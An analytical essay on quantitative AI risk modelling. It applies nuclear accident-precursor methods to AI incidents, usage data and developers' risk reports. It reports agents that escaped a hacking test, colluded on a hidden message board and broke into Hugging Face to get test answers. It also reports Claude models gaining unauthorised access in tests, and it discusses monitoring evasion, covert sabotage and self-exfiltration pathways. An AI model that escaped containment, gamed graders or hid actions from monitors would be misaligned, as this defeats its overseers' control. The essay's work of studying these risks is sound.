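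Righetti proposes running trials about every six months to check the benchmarks that companies apply to each new model in between. A company would then release some AI models before the relevant trial was complete, which is tolerable only if misuse in the meantime is unlikely and the company can tighten its safeguards afterwards. It can tighten them on a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't take back a model's weights (the files needed to run a copy) after publishing them, so the trial has to be finished before the weights are published.

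## Incidents, misuse reports and usage data as evidence

No trial can measure how many people will try to misuse an AI model after its release, how often they will try, or how much damage they will do. Risk modellers have to estimate these from real-world evidence, mostly reports of attacks, failures and near misses. Nuclear regulators in the United States have worked this way since 1979 and have a method for estimating how close an event came to being an accident.

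### How close a reactor came to damage

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The year before, a review committee had urged the NRC to apply the analysis used in its major reactor risk study to significant events. Plant operators must report certain kinds of event, and a contractor screens out about 85% of the reports, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). Analysts assess the rest, and when they need a calculation, they use a risk model of the plant involved.

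The result is the probability that the event would have gone on to damage the reactor core. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page, an event with a probability of at least one in a million is normally a precursor. A probability of at least one in 10,000 makes it "important", and at least one in 1,000 makes it "significant".

On 10 August 2020, a storm with winds over 100 miles per hour hit the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa and damaged all six of its outside power sources. The reactor shut down, and two emergency diesel generators supplied power until operators restored an outside line about 25 hours later. Debris clogged a strainer in the water system that cools one generator, but operators bypassed the strainer and the generator kept running.

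The NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) enters the event into the plant's risk model by setting the probability of losing outside power in a storm to 1 and the probability of every other initial failure to zero. It counts equipment that had failed or was unavailable as failed, namely the clogged strainer and a fire pump that was out for maintenance, and it assumes outside power could not be restored within 12 hours. Equipment that worked keeps its ordinary probability of failing, so the calculation still allows for generator failure even though both generators ran throughout.

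The estimated probability was 8 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 1,250, with a 90% range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. About 35% of the risk came from a single sequence in which both generators and two high-pressure cooling systems fail and nobody restores power within half an hour. If the analysis had not counted the plant's portable backup equipment, the estimate would have been about 1 in 130. The NRC rated the event as high risk even though the emergency systems stayed functional and inspectors found no violations, as slides from its *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* show.

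The storm also exposed gaps in the risk model, which had no step for bypassing a clogged strainer and did not account for the option of pumping in water from the fire system. The analyst added both before running the calculation.

Counting events would give a poor picture of the risk. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. Even this mature system has gaps in its reporting. One of the ten precursors in 2024 was identified through an inspection, and the plant had filed no event report on it.

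### The same calculation for a cyberattack

The same method works for the ransomware example. Suppose a security firm stops a gang that has just gained administrator powers on a company's network. Steps 1 and 2 have happened, so the analyst sets the probability of each to 100%. Steps 3 and 4 keep their usual values of 80% and 25%, so the attack had a 20% chance of ending in a payment, compared with 2% for an attempt about which nothing is known. Ten such near misses in a year would amount to two expected payments, even if no victim paid.

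This measures how close the attacks came, but it doesn't show whether the 50% at step 2 is still right. For that, the analyst needs to know how many attempts reached step 2 and how many failed there. The NRC knows how many reactors it regulates and how long each has run. Nobody has a comparable count of attempts to misuse AI, and each kind of evidence about them leaves out something different:

| Evidence | Nodes it can inform | What an analyst still needs |
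|---|---|---|
| Developers' threat-intelligence reports | Number of actors; steps where AI helped; safeguard failure | Undetected campaigns and failed attempts |
| Usage monitoring | Attempts; safeguard failure | The detector's error rates; what users did next |
| Incident databases | Damage; pathways missing from the risk model | Consistent severity ratings; unreported cases |
| Outside leading indicators | Number of actors; attempts; attackers' skill | How closely each indicator follows the node |

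### An espionage campaign that used Claude

AI developers publish threat-intelligence reports about accounts they have banned and campaigns they have disrupted. A prominent case from 2025 involved GTG-1002, a group linked to the Chinese state. According to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), the group built a framework around Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign.

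The GTG-1002 case is most useful as evidence that skilled attackers use AI. The language model behind most of SaferAI's estimates predicted that AI tools would hinder such attackers, but the group evidently did not consider them a hindrance. An analyst should raise the number of capable groups expected to use AI, and probably also the number of targets each can pursue, since the group wanted speed.

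The group got useful work out of Claude Code, so the model's refusals did not stop it, but Anthropic's monitoring eventually did. The analyst can lower the risk model's estimate of how well refusals work against a determined state group, but cannot estimate the share of such campaigns that monitoring catches, because undetected campaigns are missing from the record.

The chance of success is harder to estimate. In a hypothetical example, a group using AI attacks 20 organisations and gets into four, a 20% success rate. If the group got into 15% of its targets before it used AI, the uplift is only five percentage points, and 20 attempts are far too few to detect it. Entering the full 20% in a risk model as the effect of AI would include break-ins that the group would have managed anyway.

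Trends in these reports are also ambiguous, because the number of published cases depends on how many campaigns there are, what share the developer detects, and what share of those it publishes. If the count rises from 20 to 40 in a year, misuse may have doubled, or detection may have improved from 25% to 50%. Running the current detector over the previous year's logs would help distinguish these explanations. The developer also has an incentive to publish campaigns it disrupted, which are good publicity for its monitoring, rather than embarrassing ones it failed to stop.

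Analysts can roughly estimate how many incidents went unrecorded by comparing two lists. If a developer knows of 40 AI-assisted break-ins, the police know of 30, and six are on both lists, the standard estimate of the total is 40 × 30 / 6 = 200, of which 136 are on neither list. This assumes that being on one list doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other, which is often false for AI incidents. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that intelligence agencies and journalists found some state influence campaigns that had left no signal in any developer's systems.

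### What usage data can count

Developers can also analyse overall use of their models, which gives them the total number of users or conversations that threat reports lack. Gomez and colleagues cite two examples relevant to manipulation and psychological harm. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic examined 1.5 million Claude conversations and found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than 1 in 1,000, though the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

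Neither figure is a count of people harmed by AI. Some of the ChatGPT users would have been ill anyway, and a conversation with the potential to disempower someone may have had no effect. The two companies also use different definitions, so a modeller can't add the figures together or use one to check the other. The rise in Anthropic's figure is probably more informative than its level, provided that the company measured both periods in the same way.

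Counting rare misuse is harder still. Suppose that 100 of 10 million conversations are serious attempts at a cyberattack, and that an automated detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag about 10,090 conversations, of which 90 are real attempts. An analyst who counted every flag as an attempt would overestimate the number of attempts about a hundredfold. Subtracting the expected false alarms works only if the analyst knows the false-alarm rate almost exactly. If the rate is really 0.101%, the detector produces another 100 false alarms, more than the 90 real attempts it catches.

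Human reviewers could check a random 1,000 of the flagged conversations. They would find about nine real attempts, which is enough for a rough estimate of how many real attempts the detector caught in total. To find out how many it missed, the developer has to test it on known attacks, and real attacks may be better disguised than the test cases.

### Signs from outside the company

Some indicators, such as attackers' skill, can change before any attack takes place. If groups with little technical ability start carrying out attacks that used to require experts, the risk model's estimate for an unskilled group at that step is probably too low. But ready-made criminal software has the same effect, so an analyst needs evidence of how the attackers worked before attributing the change to AI.

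Another indicator is the price of access to AI services. Lower prices should lead to more attempts at misuse, but a price can also fall because few criminals want the service. The number of buyers would help distinguish these two cases.

The lag of open-weight models is the time between an ability first appearing in a closed model and first appearing in one that anyone can download. It matters because a developer can't ban or monitor people who run downloaded models, and those users can often remove the models' refusals. In the ransomware example, the more capable AI model added $64 million of harm a year, against a tolerance of $20 million. If a third of attackers can switch to an equally capable open-weight model, their share of the added harm is $21 million, which exceeds the tolerance even if the company's safeguards stop everyone else.

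Such a calculation needs a number for the lag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicted that many outside models, including open-source ones, "will soon reach comparable capabilities". This is a reason to watch the indicator, but the company gave no measurement that a modeller could use.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 hacking tasks. Agents that were supposed to work separately set up a message board inside an OpenAI system for installing software, shared ways of reaching the internet, and searched other companies' systems for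 answers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of at least one, and obtained some private data.

The agents gained nothing from this in the test. Most already had the answers in other ways but believed that the grader also checked how they had found them, which OpenAI's version of the grader did not do.

This was a loss-of-control incident, and it affects the nodes of a risk model very unevenly:

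| Node | Evidence from the incident | Reasonable change |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are able to break into a real company | They did so, using flaws that nobody had known about | Raise sharply |
| Agents leave the test environment | They did so under reduced safeguards, on very hard tasks | Raise for similar tests, and by less for ordinary use |
| The developer notices in time | 54 days passed between the first unintended internet access and the alert that exposed the activity | Lower, then revise once there is evidence about the new monitoring |
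| Agents seek to cause serious damage once outside | They wanted test answers | Little change |
| The public product refuses harmful requests | The test did not use the same safeguards | No change |
| Number of criminals using AI | No criminals took part | No direct change |

The details of the incident also suggest new nodes for a risk model. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a previously solved one. The chance of an escape should probably depend on whether the agent can finish its task, and on how long it keeps trying, since the agents involved used unusually large amounts of reasoning.

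A risk model needs at least two nodes for detection, one for somebody noticing a warning sign and another for somebody with authority understanding it. An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, the agents overloaded the software system and the security team rebuilt it, but the leaders of that response did not know what the message board was for. OpenAI's account suggests that understanding was weaker than noticing.

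Many agents took part, but they copied methods and goals from each other, so an analyst should treat this as closer to one observation than to hundreds of separate escapes. Other incidents add some independent evidence. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions an incident, disclosed by OpenAI a day earlier, in which a pre-release model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub. OpenAI later described incidents at outside testing companies, including one in which a configuration error gave models access to the internet. An escape made possible by such an error is weaker evidence of a model's abilities than one in which the model had to break through working security controls. To estimate an escape rate from any of these incidents, an analyst also needs the number of test runs in which an escape could have occurred.

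OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". An analyst using the NRC's method would try to estimate how close it came to serious harm by setting the probabilities of the escape and the break-in to 1, then asking what else had to go wrong. The agents' narrow goal of finding test answers probably limited the damage a good deal. But the NRC's method gives things that went right their ordinary chance of going wrong, so the analyst would still have to include the chance of a more dangerous goal. There is no record of past failures from which to estimate that chance.

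The independent evidence also covers only a short period. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). For the missed warnings in May, analysts depend mainly on OpenAI's own account.

### Can anyone classify incidents consistently?

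Public databases gather incidents from many developers. The AI Incident Database is one of the best known, and MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the database's reports by type and severity of harm. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models with expert reviewers on ten incidents. Two experts rated each incident separately and then agreed on a shared answer, which the researchers used to score the models.

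The experts agreed least about severity, which a modeller would need for the damage node. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU AI Act. Several language models did at least as well on severity, but that is an easy standard to meet because the two experts often disagreed. The comparison also favours the models slightly, because an answer that two experts have discussed is likely to contain fewer slips than either expert's first attempt.

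The models did much worse on EU risk levels, and four of the eight models scored below chance. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 study the mistakes and propose clearer instructions. With these, it matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on all five classifications. But the researchers had developed the instructions on the same ten incidents, so the result may not hold for new ones. They plan a larger study with some incidents held back for testing.

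Sorting incidents better would make a database more useful for finding pathways that a risk model lacks. The number of entries still wouldn't measure how often harm occurs, because the database can only include incidents that somebody noticed and reported.

### Ten incidents and an escalation scheme

Evidence can also disappear earlier, through the rules that determine which incidents get passed on. Gomez and colleagues built a scheme of eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, drawing on rules from health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety. They applied it to ten incidents, most of them real, and varied the details to see when the outcome would change. The scheme called for escalating five, issuing an alert for two and discarding three.

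It worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as the GTG-1002 campaign. The companion post by Gomez and Machado names three patterns in the EU AI Act and California's AI law SB 53 that could lead regulators to miss incidents, and the paper adds a fourth.

Most of the triggers in these laws require confirmed harm. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The developer may detect the theft but never learn of the harm it caused, and police investigating that harm may not know where the model came from. Health authorities avoid this problem with smallpox by requiring notification of even a single case.

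Both laws also assess incidents one at a time. Users of xAI's Grok created about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak of one episode. A single image might rate as moderate harm, but the total harm was severe. EU rules already require banks to assess computer failures together when they have the same root cause.

Companies would struggle to apply some legal thresholds within days, such as whether an incident infringes "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". SB 53 sets clearer thresholds, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage, but these exclude much smaller incidents that would still be informative.

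The pattern that appears only in the paper concerns harms with no clear beginning or end, such as chatbots worsening some users' mental health. For these harms, a rule that takes effect when an incident happens will be triggered all the time or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a baseline and reporting unusual changes from it, as banks do with fraud losses. Developers could use such a baseline directly in a risk model, but they would first have to agree on what to count.

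The study is better evidence about these gaps than about the proposed scheme. The same team designed the scheme, chose the incidents and judged the results, and ten cases cannot show how many incidents the scheme would miss in practice. The scheme's severity ratings also needed some interpretation. The team escalated both the deepfakes and the psychological harm as severe in aggregate, although neither reached the "severe" level in any single category of harm.

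A risk modeller should also keep some of the cases the scheme discards. It dropped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. That may be sensible for an international response, but a modeller can include the case at a low weight and increase the weight if evidence of AI use emerges. The scheme also dropped a case in which OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities about a user's violent conversations before a school shooting. AI did not cause the attack, but the case is evidence for a safeguard node in the risk model, namely whether a company acts on its own warnings.

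### Reporting duties and the AI Office

Under the EU's *Code of Practice*, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure after learning that their model caused it, or that there is reason to suspect it did. For serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights, they have 15 days, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Because reasonable suspicion is enough in infrastructure cases, a report doesn't require certainty about the model's role, but it still requires that harm has occurred.

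OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) consider it reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be. If an agent escaped without affecting anything outside, the escape would be almost as informative about containment, but on Gomez and colleagues' reading of the Act, it would usually not qualify as a serious incident.

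The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill that two members of Congress introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, has a different gap. It cites the incident as an example of the danger, but its duty to report losses of control would apparently not have covered it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the duty applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a structured test.

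The AI Office has encouraged companies to study usage as well as individual incidents. At a meeting with signatories of the *Code of Practice* on 17 July 2026, it presented ways in which analysing how people use a model after release can support monitoring and risk assessment (summarised in CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*). The Code also requires companies to forecast when they will have a model above the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and usage data could inform these forecasts. If customers already use a model for tasks that the next tier describes, the forecast date is too late. But the model in the Hugging Face incident had no customers, so a company would have to include internal use as well.

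The meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company go further than it otherwise would because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe model. The AI Office wants companies to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A company relying on one would need good outside indicators, because its argument depends on how many attackers can already get equivalent help elsewhere and would switch to it.

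## Close readings of model reports and safety cases

Developers combine test results, incidents and usage data in model reports, which have different names. A system card accompanies the release of a new AI model, while a risk report covers all of a company's models up to a certain date. The Model Report under the EU's *Code of Practice* goes to the AI Office, so outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish.

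Three assessments from the second half of 2026 draw conclusions from evidence in quite different ways. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, considers whether the company's AI models could contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. In November, Anthropic assessed whether Claude Mythos 5.2 had reached CB-2, the second of the company's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results of that assessment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a critical commentary. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains why the company gave GPT-6 Astra its top rating for hacking ability.

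| Question | Anthropic on misalignment, August | Anthropic on biology, November | OpenAI on cyber, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it state a pathway? | Yes, eight | In part: expert teams work through set scenarios | It describes an ability, not the steps to harm |
| Does it link tests to steps? | Yes, through a list of claims | In part: the trial covers planning and analysis | The evidence supports a single rating |
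| Does it say in advance what result would change the conclusion? | The ratings are in words, so this is a matter of judgement | Not clearly, according to Mowshowitz | Yes, but as a definition in words |
| Does it use incidents or usage data? | Yes | It relies on a trial | The definition doesn't call for any |
| Does it estimate risk? | Yes: "low" | No: threshold not reached | No: "Critical" capability |

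### From a Critical rating to stronger protections

In July 2026, OpenAI rated its three GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

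A single sentence connects this finding to a decision. It begins "Accordingly, we significantly strengthened our protections". A more dangerous model does need better safeguards, but the sentence leaves out most of the nodes in a risk model. In the ransomware example, the rating is evidence only about steps 1 and 2, the break-in and the takeover of the network, which isn't enough to calculate what share of malicious attempts the protections have to stop. "Significantly" could mean that the protections went from stopping 50% of attempts to stopping 70%, or from 70% to 99%.

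The condition about tools and access also leaves a node in the risk model implicit. Testers give the model both, but a criminal has to obtain them and get past the safeguards.

The risk can also change while the rating stays the same. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. The agents use existing capabilities, so the rating doesn't need to change, but running continuously could increase the number of attempts or the time an AI spends acting without supervision. Critical is also the top of the scale, so a much more capable successor would get the same rating.

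### Anthropic's eight pathways

The August *Risk Report* covers three core threat models: misalignment, automated research and development (R&D), and biological and chemical weapons. It does not include cyberattacks among them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds the omission odd but accepts that there is an argument for it, which is that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough.

The misalignment part is the closest of the three to a risk model. It applies to Claude Mythos 5 and to "Model 2", an unreleased model that Anthropic considers slightly more capable overall. The eight pathways include an AI that undermines safety research, one that plants hidden weaknesses in code for later models to use, one that copies itself to outside computers, and one that distorts decisions inside a major government.

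Anthropic then splits the expected harm by type of misalignment. Some misalignment is already known. Unknown misalignment could be pervasive, affecting the AI's behaviour across many situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in particular ones. For each type, the harm is roughly a product:

Expected harm = chance that the misalignment exists × harm if nobody intervenes × chance that nobody intervenes in time

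| Type of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if nobody intervenes | Chance that nobody intervenes in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since examples exist | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, rated together with the harm | Low, rated together with the chance | Low |

Two more terms cover deliberately engineered misalignment and pathways missing from the list. Anthropic rates both low. It bases the rating for missing pathways mainly on its own attempt to think of others. That is weak evidence, though Murray and colleagues set the equivalent term in their cyber risk models to zero.

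### Following one pathway to the verdict

Anthropic argues that an AI model working inside the company and trying to sabotage a safety research project would probably have to act several times to do catastrophic harm. It also argues that many of these actions would happen where the company monitors its models, that the monitoring would catch at least one, and that staff would then correct the problem. It concludes that catastrophic harm of this kind "is likely to be mitigated". Anthropic combines this conclusion with its ratings for the other terms to reach the overall verdict that the risk is low.

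Anthropic's tests of its monitoring help estimate the chance of catching an action. If the AI acts five times and the monitoring has a 40% chance of catching each action, the OR rule gives a 92% chance of catching at least one. But this assumes that the five chances are independent, and an AI skilled enough to hide one action can probably hide the next.

The whole argument therefore depends on Anthropic's Claim 1, "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Anthropic also uses this claim to argue that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, because its tests would have revealed misalignment that a model couldn't hide. The first and last terms in the product both rely on this assumption, so multiplying them as if they were independent understates the risk.

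In an example with invented figures, an analyst believes before testing that there is a 10% chance that the AI is misaligned, and a 10% chance that a misaligned AI can hide its misalignment. Monitoring catches 40% of the actions of an AI that can't hide its misalignment and 4% of the actions of one that can.

| The AI is | Chance before testing | Chance of looking clean in tests | Chance after clean tests | Chance that five later actions all go unnoticed |
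|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90% | 95% | 98.4% | – |
| Misaligned, can't hide | 9% | 5% | 0.5% | 8% |
| Misaligned, can hide | 1% | 90% | 1.0% | 82% |

Clean tests lower the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 1.6%, but most of the misaligned AIs that pass are ones that can hide. The chance that the AI is misaligned and nobody notices is about 0.9%. An analyst who multiplied 1.6% by 15%, the average chance before testing that a misaligned AI would go unnoticed, would get 0.24%, just over a quarter of the correct figure.

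Anthropic seems to allow for this to some extent, since it considers harm from pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. It also lists as limitations of its assessment that AI models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. The argument still lacks a probability for Claim 1 and a test result that would lead the company to abandon that claim.

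The scope of a monitoring test also matters. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview in April and corrected it three days later to make clear that its adversarial testing had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. If every alarm has to pass through that component and someone then has to understand it, the system can work no better than the component does. OpenAI's experience with the agents that broke into Hugging Face shows that understanding the alarm can be the less reliable step.

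### Incidents that changed a verdict

Anthropic has revised its assessment of misalignment risk in response to evidence at least once. It called the risk "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, attributes the change to disclosures of incidents. Risk models are meant to support this kind of updating, but a move from "very low" to "low" could mean that the risk doubled or that it rose a hundredfold.

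Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four of the incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. They also ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions.

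Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the company discovered the fourth incident, which dated from January, while assembling material for METR in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

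These numbers let an analyst calculate an incident rate, which most incident reports don't allow, but the analyst has to choose the right denominator. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The smaller collection is the better basis for a rate, because the larger one includes many runs in which no such incident could have happened. Even that rate applies mainly to one faulty setup, because all four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner.

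The incidents are weak evidence about whether Claude has dangerous goals, since it had been told that the targets were simulated. They are better evidence about the last steps in the sabotage argument. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, and it first searched in the wrong place. An analyst should therefore lower the estimate of how quickly the company notices problems. The second search justifies raising that estimate only part of the way back. It was very large, but a Claude model reviewing Claude's transcripts might overlook the same things each time.

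When Anthropic reached its verdict, it had also not yet reviewed transcripts from a separate incident in which Mythos 5 misbehaved during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. In September, it was still only planning to review them.

A revised verdict also affects any assessment that used the old one for comparison. On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared the new model with Claude Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. It argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Three weeks later, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with looser safeguards, as low rather than very low. The comparison may still be sound, but the verdict on Opus 5 has to change with the verdict on the model used for comparison.

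Safeguards can fail in ways that tests of the safeguards don't reveal. The Next Web reports that the August document disclosed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, and that the company downgraded its February verdict. Contractors probably pose less danger than the general public, but the case shows that a KCI needs to include coverage, the share of traffic the safeguard runs on. If a filter catches 95% of dangerous requests but runs on only 90% of traffic, it stops 85.5% of them. The other 14.5% get through, almost three times the 5% that the filter's accuracy would suggest.

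### A threshold with a number and one without

Anthropic's threshold for automated R&D is unusually specific. It is met when AI has doubled the rate of progress from what it was before AI assistance. In August the company concluded that its models had not reached it.

METR reviewed this conclusion, with extensive access to non-public data, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up R&D inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3.

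An estimate of 1.9 is below the threshold of 2, but too close to it to show that the true figure is also below 2. If 1.9 is the median, there is a 5% chance that the true figure exceeds 3, and the uncertainty is lognormal (with a longer tail on the high side), then the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 43%. Whether the company has crossed the threshold depends on the standard of proof, which the threshold doesn't specify. A rule triggered by a 10% chance of a doubling would easily have taken effect, while one that required 90% confidence would not. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision in November that Mythos 5.2 didn't trigger this category either.

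The biology assessment has the opposite problem, because it reports many numbers but no clear threshold for them. Expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one of them about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

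The conclusion depends on which of these figures represents the node. If the risk comes from speed, the change is large. 16 hours is two working days, so the model made the teams about 7.5 times as fast, compared with 4.2 times for its predecessor. If the obstacle is coming up with a plan that works, feasibility is the right measure, and little has changed. The participants' own statements are also weak evidence, because people without the model did not attempt the same task. Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not reached CB-2 but asks what higher number would have triggered it. Anthropic could have answered this before the trial, for instance by saying it would reconsider if any team scored 6 for feasibility.

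METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February version, found that the document did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. This finding does not mean that the risk was high, which is why it helps to judge the reasoning separately from the conclusion.

Reviews also differ in what the reviewers could see and disclose. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR staff had only the internal version of the August document. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. For the R&D review, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. The discovery of the fourth hacking incident suggests that wide access is useful even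 before the reviewers start work, because the company has to collect the evidence for them.

### From fixed thresholds to judgement

Anthropic used to rely much more on fixed thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original version of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defined capability levels and the safeguards required at each. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 it replaced this policy with a substantially different version, then published its first risk report under the new policy. The report assesses the level of catastrophic risk given the capabilities of Anthropic's models and the measures for limiting harm. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had a full chapter on risk reports and their external review,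 and covered the old safety levels in an appendix.

One reason for the change appears in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, also from early 2026. To avoid difficult, subjective judgements about whether the model had reached a capability threshold, Anthropic assessed the risk directly and found it "very low but not negligible". This is a good reason, because when a model is close to a threshold, a company can spend a lot of effort on a yes-or-no question whose answer doesn't show how much harm to expect.

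But subjective judgement is still needed. It now applies to the risk instead of the capability, and the risk has more nodes to judge. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 document, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to bring the public version into line with the later one. It is harder for readers to tell whether two versions of a judgement used the same standard than to compare two versions of an argument. The remaining thresholds can also change. Anthropic updated its thresholds for both automated R&D and novel biological and chemical weapons between the February and August risk reports.

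OpenAI kept its thresholds but used judgement to classify a model near one of them. In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, it treated the reasoning version of the model as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, while saying it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

Applying safeguards can be the right decision even if the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold. If failing to apply needed safeguards would be ten times as bad as applying unneeded ones, the company should apply them whenever the chance that they are needed is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. OpenAI didn't state the probability or how much worse one mistake would be than the other, but its decision implies that it thought the chance was high enough to justify the safeguards.

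Judgement can also lead a company to wait, as when Anthropic did not treat the R&D threshold as crossed, although METR found it plausible that it had been. The two cases differ, since METR also thought the risk was low, but a reader can't tell whether the companies applied different standards or reached different estimates. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's decisions near a threshold as "a function of vibes" and adds that most of them turn out well. A written estimate would let others check whether the decisions continue to turn out well.

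### An open model that refused nothing

SaferAI, which developed much of the risk modelling described earlier, has evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 by only a few months in SaferAI's cyber and biology tests. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that SaferAI set.

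These results combine a KRI with a KCI, and the combination matters more than either alone. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos made the same point: "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." In the ransomware example, good enough safeguards kept the added harm from the stronger AI model to about $20 million a year. The weaker model would add $40 million, twice as much, if it were an open model that refused nothing and the same criminals used it.

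An evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had less stark results. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, which implies that it blocked some. CAISI also found that the model might resist attempts to bypass its refusals better than other Chinese open-weight models. The two evaluations used different questions, so their results don't contradict each other. The difference matters little for a risk model because, as CAISI notes, people who run GLM-5.2 on their own computers can circumvent its safeguards however robust they are. A modeller should set the refusal node near zero for any attacker with the skill to do this.

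Refusals can also make capability hard to measure. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. A refusal is good evidence about the safeguard but almost no evidence about what the AI model could do without it. An analyst who scored refused tasks as failures would therefore set the capability node too low. The reported findings cover capability and refusals, not the harm that would follow.

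### Safety cases

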